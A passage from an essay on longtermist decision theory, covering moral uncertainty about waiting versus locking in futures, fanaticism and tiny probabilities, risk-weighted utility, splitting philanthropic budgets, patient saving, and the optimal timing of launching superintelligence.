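The earlier model of waiting can show how these methods treat a permanent choice. Suppose three theories are equally likely, and each has an ideal future that is worthless according to the other two. Humanity could make one of these futures permanent now, or it could wait. Waiting carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, but if humanity survives, it has a 60% chance of discovering and choosing the future that is in fact best. Whichever theory is true, waiting achieves 54% of the possible value in expectation.

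Someone who follows their favourite theory should not wait. On that theory, making its ideal permanent now is worth 1 and waiting is worth only 0.54, because later people might abandon the right answer, even if others would call that moral progress. My Favourite Option also fails to support waiting, because each ideal future is the best choice on one theory, while waiting is not the best choice on any.

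If the stakes are equal on all three theories, waiting has a higher expected value (0.54) than making one theory's ideal permanent at once (0.33). But if the stakes on one theory are more than about 2.3 times as high as on the other two, the best choice is to make that theory's ideal permanent at once, even though it has a two-thirds chance of being worthless. If waiting achieved 99% of the possible value instead of 54%, this would still be the best choice when the stakes were 200 times as high, and the pairwise comparison multiplied the unbounded theory's values by far more than that, 10,000. Stakes that are very large on only one theory can therefore be a reason against moral reflection.

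The example, however, assumes that we already know each theory's ideal future. Someone certain that only happiness matters might still have no idea which kinds of mind are happiest. If acting now on the high-stakes theory had only a 30% chance of achieving its ideal, waiting would be better even on that theory, and raising its stakes would strengthen the case for waiting. So expected value supports keeping options open most reliably when we still have a lot to learn about which futures are best according to the high-stakes theories.

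The parliament and the bargaining approach give waiting the strongest support. If the delegates voted today without a deal, each theory would have a one-in-three chance of getting its ideal future. Waiting gives the true theory a 54% chance, so every delegate who believes in their own theory should vote to wait. A theory with higher stakes can't overrule the others, and the delegates don't need a common scale to see that they all gain. Treating the theories as incomparable gives a weaker and odder result. It rules out choosing one of the three futures at random, because waiting is better on every theory, but it doesn't rule out deliberately picking any one of them.

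Even a parliament would not always choose to wait. If each theory could achieve 80% of what it values with only a third of the galaxies, the delegates would do better to divide the universe permanently today. Waiting also requires them to trust the people who will decide later. A delegate who thought later generations had only a one-in-five chance of accepting their theory, even if it were true, would prefer the one-in-three chance now.

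## Small chances of enormous value

Suppose humanity can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Forethought uses this choice to explain why theories on which value grows in proportion to resources can seem fanatical. Common-sense utopia needs only one solar system. If a near-best future means equally good societies around nine tenths of the 10^22 stars within reach, then on such theories the gamble has about 9 × 10^16 times the expected value of the utopia, although it would almost certainly kill everyone.

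The gamble is worth 0.000009. On a bounded theory on which the utopia is worth 0.8, the utopia is about 90,000 times as valuable as the gamble. Forethought's illustrative score for the utopia on an unbounded theory is 0.0001, which is still more than the gamble is worth. The gamble is better only on theories on which the utopia is worth less than 0.000009, as it would be if value were a count of star systems.

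Someone who takes the gamble need not be a fanatic. They might accept one chance in 100,000 and refuse one in a billion, whereas a fanatic would accept either for a large enough prize.

Tiny chances of enormous value can also favour reducing existential risk over aiming for the best possible future. Russell (2021) notes in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that, on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Rejecting this kind of reasoning means giving up some arguments for preventing extinction, as well as some for aiming at the best possible future.

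### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
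|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 11,507 | 10^11,507 | 0.001% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

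- **Recklessness:** however good a sure thing is, and however tiny a chance is, the theory prefers that chance of some large enough finite good.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.
- **Intransitivity:** the theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof uses the same kind of steps as the devil's swaps. If a theory is not timid, a slightly lower chance is always worth accepting for some larger prize. A finite number of these steps can lower the chance from certainty to any level above zero. If the ranking is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless, or "fanatical", as it is more commonly called. A theory that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

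The real universe is too small for most of the devil's swaps. Starting from one common-sense utopia, 22 tenfold increases would fill all 10^22 star systems, at a total risk of only about 2%. To get down to a 0.001% chance of success through swaps that each carry a 0.1% risk, humanity would need 11,507 of them, and each would add less than half a percent to the number of utopias. Refusing a 0.1% risk for such a small gain seems much less timid than refusing it to make a good future ten times larger. The trilemma is therefore a serious problem for any general theory of risk, but it gives weaker support to this particular gamble.

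*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) takes a more relaxed view of the devil's offers, arguing that formal decision theory fails when values are huge and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a reasonable response to the offers, but donors and governments would still need a way to tell when the stakes are too large for the theory.

### The defence of fanaticism

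Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one life or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10^100.

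Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

A common defence of expected value is that maximising it works best in the long run. If 100,000 civilisations took the 0.001% gamble, one would succeed on average, and on a linear theory its success would far outweigh all the lost utopias. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that each of us lives only once. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so a policy of taking long shots could still turn out well overall. This reply suits donors better than humanity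 as a whole, which could take our gamble only once.

Wilkinson's next argument is about scale. Suppose somebody prefers a 0.001% chance of a huge prize to a sure good worth 1, but prefers a sure good worth 1,000 to the same chance of any prize, however large. Multiplying every value in the first choice by 1,000 would then reverse their preference, even though the probabilities and the ratio between the values stay the same.

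They could avoid this by refusing the 0.001% chance however small the sure good was. But then, somewhere between 0.001% and certainty, there would be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, would be better than a trivial good at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to accept than fanaticism. Someone who thinks value has an upper limit can reply that scale matters because a society worth 1,000 may already be close to that limit.

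Fanaticism has its own drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if an infinite good would be better than any finite one, a reckless person must prefer even the smallest chance of it to any finite good. They imagine our descendants dividing their resources between a finite utopia and research into creating infinite value, which these descendants think is almost certainly impossible. If the descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research and never stop, because they might never be completely certain that it would fail.

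For people alive today, pursuing infinite value might still mean preserving humanity, since a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to achieve it if anyone could. But their reasons for acting would change. The main benefit of preventing climate change, for example, might be a slightly higher chance of an infinite good rather than better lives for many future generations.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

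People who reject expected value and rely only on stochastic dominance can still have reason to accept some long shots. Stochastic dominance compares the options' chances of reaching each level of total value. By itself, it does not rank our gamble against the utopia, because the utopia is more likely to reach low levels of value but less likely to reach very high ones.

Wilkinson explains a result of Tarsney's that changes this by adding uncertainty about events we can't affect, such as lives in distant galaxies. Let *B* be the unknown value of those events, *v* the value of common-sense utopia and ε the gamble's chance of success. Suppose we want the universe's total value to reach some level *u*. The utopia makes the difference if *B* falls short of *u* by no more than *v*. The gamble makes the difference with probability ε whenever *B* falls short at all, provided that its prize is large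 enough to make up the shortfall. So the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching *u* when

$$\varepsilon\,P(B<u) \ge P(u-v \le B < u).$$

If *B* is spread widely enough, it is unlikely to fall in the narrow range just below *u*, and the inequality can hold at every level. It does hold if *B* has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails, whose scale is at least *v*/ε, and the prize is large enough. Here the scale must be at least 100,000 times the value of common-sense utopia. Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has a suitable shape. He also argues that the result covers many gambles with chances as low as one in a billion, and probably lower.

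This position is less extreme than fanaticism, because smaller chances require greater uncertainty about the rest of the universe. But the result depends heavily on the tails of the distribution. It would fail if *B* had a worst possible value, since only the sure utopia would guarantee a total better than that minimum. People can also reject the calculation if they think only the difference humanity makes should count.

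Wilkinson uses the result to argue for full fanaticism. Suppose you would reject the gamble if you knew everything else about the universe, but must accept it because you are unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Years of archaeology could remove that uncertainty, and you already know that you would then reject the gamble whatever you found, so it seems irrational to accept it now. A fanatic avoids this problem by preferring the gamble both before and after the research, if the prize is large enough.

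However, Russell shows that fanatics face the same kind of problem. Fanaticism allows a lottery to be better than any prize it could give. Suppose two independent lotteries are like this, and the second is slightly better than the first. Once you learned the second lottery's prize, whatever it was, you would consider it no better than the first lottery, whose prize is still unknown. So a fanatic can choose the second lottery while knowing that learning its prize would count against that choice.

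Beckstead and Thomas make a related argument that the ranking of our options should not depend on distant events that we can't affect. Russell uses coin tosses to show that this cannot always be true. Lottery *W* creates two happy lives if the first toss is heads, four if the first heads comes on the second toss, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. A separate coin toss determines which of two other lotteries, *X* and *Y*, creates a single life. The other creates twice as many lives as *W*, minus one.

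*X* and *Y* each have a one-in-two chance of creating one life, a one-in-four chance of creating three, a one-in-eight chance of creating seven, and so on. *W* is better than either, so two copies of *W*, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should be better than *X* here and *Y* there. But *X* and *Y* together always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of *W*. Russell accepts that a narrower principle, limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, would still support fanaticism, but doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept only the narrower version.

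### Ignoring tiny chances or limiting value

A more direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. The simplest version fails because it depends on how finely we describe outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" might be likely even though each exact way of spending those years is too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a rule that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

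They use 0.00001 as an example of a threshold, which happens to be our gamble's chance of success. With that threshold, the utopia beats any gamble with a 0.0009% chance, but a gamble with a 0.0011% chance beats the utopia if the prize is large enough. The rule still allows long shots, and it makes tiny differences in probability near the threshold enormously important. It would rank 10^80 lives at a probability just below the threshold no higher than one life at a probability just above it.

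Putting an upper limit on value avoids the need for a threshold below which probabilities are ignored, but if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it can also favour acts that are very unlikely to work. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations also lived wonderfully. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone alive would add very little value. So it could be better to help a few people in a way that works only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible.

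It is also not enough to think that value is probably bounded. Beckstead and Thomas show that if we handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected value, and always prefer an option that is better on some theories and worse on none, any credence in a reckless theory makes us reckless too. Suppose the bounded and linear theories assign the same value to common-sense utopia. A credence of one in 10^16 in the linear theory is then enough to favour our gamble. If they instead assign the same value to the gap between extinction and the best future, favouring the gamble requires a credence of about 99.999% in the linear theory. A person who is almost sure that value is bounded could therefore accept or reject the gamble, depending on how the two theories are put on a common scale.

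### When risk aversion counts against survival

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. Maximising expected value favours the gamble, but choosing the 49 seems reasonable.

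For three outcomes with values *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub>, from worst to best, and probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, the risk-weighted value is

$$u_1 + R(p_2+p_3)(u_2-u_1) + R(p_3)(u_3-u_2).$$

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *R*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, the person is moderately risk-averse and values a 50% chance of 100 birds as much as about 35 birds for certain.

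Even with this much risk aversion, the gamble in our opening choice is about 3 × 10^14 times as valuable as the utopia on the linear theory. The ranking reverses only if the exponent is above about 4.4, and the birdwatcher would then prefer five birds for certain to a 50% chance of 100. An exponent that high still would not rule out fanaticism, because a large enough prize could always make up for the lower weight.

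Risk aversion has a more surprising effect on how we evaluate extinction. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last two columns of the table show how much each future contributes to the total, first under expected value and then under *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>.

| Future | Probability | Value | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
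|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 | 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Middling | About 99% | 10^11 | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 | −10^12 | −1.5 × 10^12 |

Preventing extinction makes the other three futures more likely, in proportion to their existing probabilities. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 therefore adds about a billion happy years in expectation. With moderate risk aversion, however, the small rise in the chance of a miserable future outweighs the benefits. Moderate risk aversion therefore favours raising the risk of extinction over lowering it. In the published abstract, Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as an argument for hastening extinction.

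With the exponent at 1.5, the result reverses if art, science and similar goods make the long happy future between two and three times as valuable. It also disappears if we ignore outcomes with a probability below one in 10,000, which removes both long extreme futures. Cutting the risk of extinction would then gain about a million happy years, while saving a hundred children, the alternative Pettigrew considers, would add about 7,000 years of life. Safety work could therefore still be the better use of the money.

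Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that even very risk-averse people should work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They add that people would be unlikely to accept extinction voluntarily, so trying to bring it about would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely. This is a strong objection to hastening extinction, but it does not restore the case for safety work that raises the chance of every kind of long future.

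Pettigrew also argues that people who are not risk-averse should take account of those who are. In one example, a mountaineer must decide whether to lead a roped group up a dangerous slope, knowing that some members would rather turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that the leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent, and that this reason does not require adopting anyone's attitude to risk.

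It is also unclear whose attitudes to risk should count when our choices determine who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a parent who could have a cautious child with uncertain prospects now, or a different, adventurous child with a safe but merely satisfactory life later. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the adventurous child's favours having a child now, so whichever child the parent had, that child's attitude would imply that the parent had chosen wrongly. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects more generally that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine attitudes to risk when different choices create different people.

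Risk aversion can also count against keeping options open. Suppose that humanity can make common-sense utopia permanent, with a value of 0.8, or leave its future open. The open future has a 90% chance of being worth 1, a 5% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 5% chance of a terrible outcome worth −1. Its expected value is 0.85, which is higher than the utopia's. But under the risk-averse weighting *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, the open future is worth only 0.78, so locking in the utopia is better. Safeguards against the terrible outcome would make the open future more attractive, but only if later people could not easily remove them.

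### Avoiding bad outcomes and making a difference

People who dislike long shots may want to avoid bad outcomes or to avoid wasting their effort. Both motives favour the certain utopia over the gamble, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite implications for preventing extinction.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of a good future worth *V* and a 20% chance of extinction, and a donor can raise the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.00001*V*. If a risk-averse person applies *R*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup> to humanity's overall chance of survival, the gain is about 0.000013*V*, a third more than the expected gain. If they instead apply it to the donor's 0.001% chance of making a difference, the gain is about 0.00000003*V*, roughly 1/300 of the expected gain.

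The same distinction matters for anyone who ignores tiny probabilities below some threshold. The donor's chance of preventing extinction may fall below it, but the 20% chance of extinction does not. Someone who applies the threshold to the probability of extinction, rather than to the donor's chance of preventing it, should therefore still value the donation.

There is good reason to care more about the outcome than about one's own part in it. Russell gives the example of Kayla, who has a slight cough and stays away from her mother's birthday in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. Staying away will probably achieve nothing, but she may still be right to do it. People who each want to make a difference themselves can also achieve less as a group. If 10,000 donors could each raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, and their effects added up, together they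 could raise it by ten points. Yet each might refuse to give because their own donation would almost certainly make no difference.

Concern about bad outcomes supports the donation so clearly only because the example leaves out miserable futures. If survival could also lead to something much worse than extinction, as in Pettigrew's model, the same concern could count against donating.

### Acceptable results across many models

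The calculations above require a probability for each outcome, but for the long-run future there may be many plausible sets of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the search for an option with acceptable results across many models rather than the best result on one. Robust satisficing would rule out our gamble on any ordinary standard, since a 99.999% chance of extinction is unacceptable however valuable the alternative. It also doesn't require us to decide exactly how much a near-best future is worth.

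Robust satisficing does not always favour keeping options open. We can illustrate this with the earlier model of waiting, in which deciding now has a 30% chance of finding the best end, waiting raises this to 60%, and any other end is worth half as much as the best. We do not know how dangerous waiting would be, so we compare three estimates.

| Risk of catastrophe while waiting | Value of deciding now | Value of waiting |
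|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Deciding now is acceptable under all three estimates if we require a value of at least 0.6, but under none of them if we require at least 0.7. Waiting is acceptable under two of the three estimates at either threshold. The choice therefore depends on how good a future we require, and someone with a linear theory may not consider anything close to common-sense utopia good enough.

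## Dividing effort between the near term and the long term

A government or foundation can divide its budget among several areas rather than choose one strategy for all of humanity, so it needs to know how much good its next million dollars would do in each area. This can be very different from how much is at stake there. The whole future may depend on avoiding a pandemic that kills everyone, but if other funders already pay for every promising way of preventing one, another million dollars will achieve little.

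### How diminishing returns lead to a split

Suppose a foundation has $200 million to give. Other donors already spend $10 million on preventing catastrophe and $1 billion on health care in poor countries. At these levels, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in prevention. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic in both areas, so each doubling of total spending adds the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does half as much good once total spending has doubled. If *x* and *y* are the final totals for prevention and health, in millions of dollars, the last dollar does equal good in both when

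$$\frac{100}{x} = \frac{1000}{y}.$$

The totals must add up to $1,210 million, so *x* is 110 and *y* is 1,100. The foundation should therefore give $100 million to each cause, even though prevention started out ten times better. A foundation with only $10 million should give it all to prevention, where its last dollar would still do five times as much good as it would for the other cause. On these figures, a donor with less than $90 million has no reason to split.

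In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) apply the same reasoning to the whole world. They suppose the world spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and the poorest people live on about $500 a year. If an extra dollar spent on reducing this risk does *k* times as much good as one given to the poorest, the best ratio of risk-reduction spending to present consumption is *k*/4,000. The table shows their two cases, where *k* is 10 and 10,000, and three others from the same formula.

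| Advantage of an extra safety dollar (*k*) | Best share of world output for safety | Left for each person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $12,470 |
| 100 | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 1,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 71% | $3,570 |
| 1 million | 99.6% | $50 |

Greaves and Tarsney think some longtermists put the advantage at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. These people could all agree that the next dollar should go to safety and still disagree about whether safety should get 0.25% of the world's output or most of it. Even the lowest figure in the table implies spending 250 times as much on safety as the world does in this example. The formula breaks down in the last row, because people living on $50 a year could not do much safety research.

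### A few decisions or nearly all of them

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish "minimal longtermism" from "expansive longtermism". On the minimal view, philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. This might take less than 2% of world output and leave most other decisions unchanged. Expansive longtermism adds three claims: that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that far-future effects are the main consideration in nearly every decision, and that both of these claims would remain true for decades even if more than half of world output went to long-term aims.

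The usual argument for longtermism supports only the minimal version, because its examples are people who can choose freely between safety work and something else. Many decisions, such as how a transport minister spends the bus budget or what someone eats for breakfast, don't include options like funding AI research or negotiating a nuclear treaty.

One argument holds that even the choice of breakfast matters for the long term. A nutritious breakfast makes you slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth probably has some effect on the far future, whether good or bad. If the future is vast enough, that effect could outweigh how good the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive, because it depends on how much the effect weakens between breakfast and the far future. Suppose a more expensive breakfast reduces safety funding by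 a millionth of its price. That reduction hardly matters if a safety dollar does 100 times as much good as an ordinary one, but it outweighs everything else about the breakfast if a safety dollar does a trillion times as much good. Even then, most people would have no idea whether faster growth makes the far future better, so they could rarely use the argument to choose a breakfast.

Expansive longtermism could also demand much more of people alive today. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a society in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and get little health care. They contrast it with one in which targeted safety work soon runs into diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity. They find the first society somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel.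 This is a good reason to expect the best long-term policy to leave people reasonably well off, though it doesn't establish how much they would have to give up.

### Giving each worldview its own budget

Uncertainty between worldviews can also justify splitting effort, even if returns never diminish. A foundation that cannot decide between a near-term and a long-term worldview might give each its own budget, perhaps in proportion to how plausible it finds them. This resembles the parliament of moral theories. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reply suggests treating concern for existing people as a "caucus" in such a parliament rather than the whole of ethics.

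Separate budgets prevent the worldview with the larger numbers from determining all the spending, but they can reduce expected value. Suppose the foundation finds a near-term and a long-term worldview equally plausible, and under each, the other's preferred cause is a tenth as good as its own. Suppose it also accepts a common scale on which the long-term cause, judged by the long-term worldview, does 100 times as much good per dollar as the near-term cause, judged by the near-term worldview. Dividing the money equally then gives up about 44% of the expected value of spending it all on the long-term cause. Someone who rejects the common scale will not count this as a loss.

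Splitting the money can also produce a worse result by the standards of both worldviews. Suppose a foundation gives each worldview's budget to a separate manager, and each manager values disease monitoring at 80% of their favourite cause and the other manager's favourite at 10%. Each manager will fund their own favourite, so if the budgets are equal, the result is worth 55% of the maximum by either worldview's standards. If both had funded the monitoring, it would have been worth 80%. A foundation that splits its money should therefore let its managers make deals with one another.

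### Spending now or saving for later

A foundation can also keep its options open by investing its money. Trammell has made the best-known case for this. A donor who waits can give away a larger sum and use knowledge that nobody has yet (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*).

Patience can be especially valuable when other donors are impatient. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies donors who fund the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient spend nothing later. The advantage of acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero. However, impatient donors also gain from moving first.

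Saving is financially worthwhile if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good, after allowing for the risk of losing it. If *r* is the yearly return, λ the yearly chance of losing the fund and *g* the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good, a donor should save when

$$(1+r)(1-\lambda) > 1+g.$$

With an annual return of 5%, a 2% annual risk of loss and costs rising by 1% a year, waiting a century would multiply the expected good by about six. If costs rose by 3% a year, waiting would reduce the expected good by about 9%. The risk of loss has to include theft, confiscation and the possibility that trustees a century from now will care about different things and spend the fund badly. Greaves and Tarsney accept these dangers but think that at least some extra saving would be an improvement, since so few philanthropists invest for the very long term.

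The formula is much harder to apply to existential risk because, as *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges, there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing that risk changes over time. A catastrophe or a lock-in could also make the savings useless. If there is a 10% chance each year that events will settle the long-run future, a fund has only a 35% chance of still being able to affect it after ten years. Ten years of growth at 5% would not make up for this, so to justify waiting, the donor would need to expect better knowledge to make each dollar about 76% more effective.

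Donors who don't know whether the decisive period will come soon or later can prepare for both. Suppose money spent now helps only if the period comes soon, and money held in reserve helps only if it comes later. If returns are logarithmic and nobody else is funding the work, the best share to spend now equals the probability that the period comes soon, whatever the reserve earns. A donor whose estimate of that probability rises from 20% to 60% should triple what they spend now and still keep 40% in reserve.

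### Why fear of extinction can reduce prevention

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a society that takes extinction seriously can spend less on preventing it, because people who think humanity may soon be gone have less reason to invest in the future.

In their model, *M* is the yearly risk of human extinction, *m* the yearly risk that an individual dies and *b* the birth rate. A family that cares equally about all its descendants multiplies the value of next year's consumption by

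$$(1-M)(1-m)(1+b).$$

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only 1 − *M* remains, because births offset individual deaths but don't protect against extinction. If people come to believe that *M* is 2% instead of 0.1%, the present value of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95% of its full value to 36%. Sea walls, basic research and slow programmes to prevent catastrophe then all look less attractive.

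Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk, because people can approve such a measure and become more patient at the same time. This exception covers much of what safety advocates propose, so the paradox is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper also derives the discount rate without modelling the decision to pay for safety, and a society that thought the risk was zero would have no reason to pay. The result is still useful to campaigners, because it implies they should pair every warning with a measure that people expect to work.

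### What different measures do

Practical proposals aim at different things, and some of them also help people today. The table sorts six by their main purpose.

| Measure | Main purpose | Main benefit to people now | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better health systems and disease monitoring | Reduce catastrophe | Less illness in poor countries | Monitoring may make it easier to control people |
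| Preventing war between great powers | Reduce catastrophe | Fewer deaths in war | Peace may protect a tyranny |
| Expiry and reauthorisation clauses | Delay lock-in | Voters can end bad rules | Good protections may lapse |
| Temporary limits on claiming space resources | Delay lock-in | Very little | Unscrupulous groups may ignore them |
| Spreading control over advanced AI | Improve what becomes permanent | Less danger of a coup | More groups must agree before anyone can pause |
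| Bed nets and cash for the poorest | Help people now | Longer and better lives | The money is not available for other aims |

Improving health systems is the clearest case of overlap between near-term and long-term work. Greaves and Tarsney cite Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the effect of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum international standard, which more than half of countries don't meet. Even if we count only the reduction in extinction risk, this would save more lives per dollar in expectation than bed nets on most of the risk estimates they consider. Patients would also benefit straight away.

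Popular aims such as better education already attract a lot of money, so an extra donor may achieve little. Efforts to limit claims on other star systems are far more neglected, so a small group might have more influence there.

An expiry clause requires a rule's supporters to win votes to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win a vote to repeal it. Suppose later generations have a 90% chance of renewing a good rule at each vote and a 50% chance of renewing a bad one. After five votes, the good rule has a 59% chance of surviving and the bad one has a 3% chance. If voters can't tell good rules from bad ones, the clause removes both equally often, so it brings no improvement.

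What happens after a rule expires matters too. If a fifty-year ban on claims to other star systems ended with no replacement, there could be a rush to seize them, and the ban would have delayed the lock-in without improving it. The treaty could instead extend the ban for ten years whenever the parties failed to agree on a replacement. That would prevent the rush, but a minority that liked the ban could keep it going by refusing every replacement. Drafters could limit the number of extensions, but they would then need to choose a final rule in advance.

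### When to launch superintelligence

The interests of present and future people may conflict most sharply over the timing of advanced AI. A delay could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to improve the institutions that AI may make permanent. But it could also deprive many people alive today of the chance to live much longer.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die, most of them within decades. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would let them live for 1,400 years by keeping their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to launch, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone still raises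 life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

This is a choice between now and never, and in practice people could wait while the technology became safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, it is worth waiting as long as the risk of catastrophe, *p*, falls each year by more than

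$$m_0(1-p) - m_1,$$

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. His figures of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, another year's wait must therefore cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points.

The 2.5% death rate is too high for short delays because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people who now have 40 years left will die towards the end of that period. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. At that rate, waiting another year needs to cut the risk by only about half a percentage point.

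The table shows the best delay if the risk starts at 20%. The first column of delays comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second uses the lower death rate. The third is based only on humanity's long-run survival. It assumes that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until a successful launch removes them.

| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Existing people, 2.5% death rate | Existing people, 0.75% death rate | Long-run survival |
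|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

The interests of existing people conflict most with humanity's long-run survival when safety improves slowly. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a relative 1% each year, existing people do best with an immediate launch, while humanity's survival prospects are best after a wait of 79 years, which few adults alive today would live to see. The first ten years of waiting would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to saving about 150 million present lives in expectation, but about 620 million people would die during that time. Someone should accept that trade if they give substantial weight to a long future, but not if they count only present people. If safety improves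 quickly, people with either view would accept a delay of at least a year or two.

The starlight lost by waiting hardly affects these figures, for the reason Bostrom gave in *Astronomical Waste*. The yearly risk of extinction from other causes matters far more in this example, so it sets the limit on how long humanity should wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that launching AGI at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes encourage them to launch too early.

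Bostrom's results also depend on other assumptions. With his death rate, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the best delay in the 10% row from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice in that row is to launch at once. Old, sick and poor people generally gain more from an early launch than young, comfortable people do, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch.

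In many of his more detailed scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, so a year of safety work might achieve much more. The plan depends on developers being willing and able to stop when deployment would be most profitable. If they would not stop, reaching the capability quickly would bring the danger sooner without the extra safety.

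A pause could also do harm. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could discredit later calls to stop, and that development could move to secret military programmes or less cooperative countries. Governments might build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, or never end it, so a pause meant to delay one lock-in could cause another.

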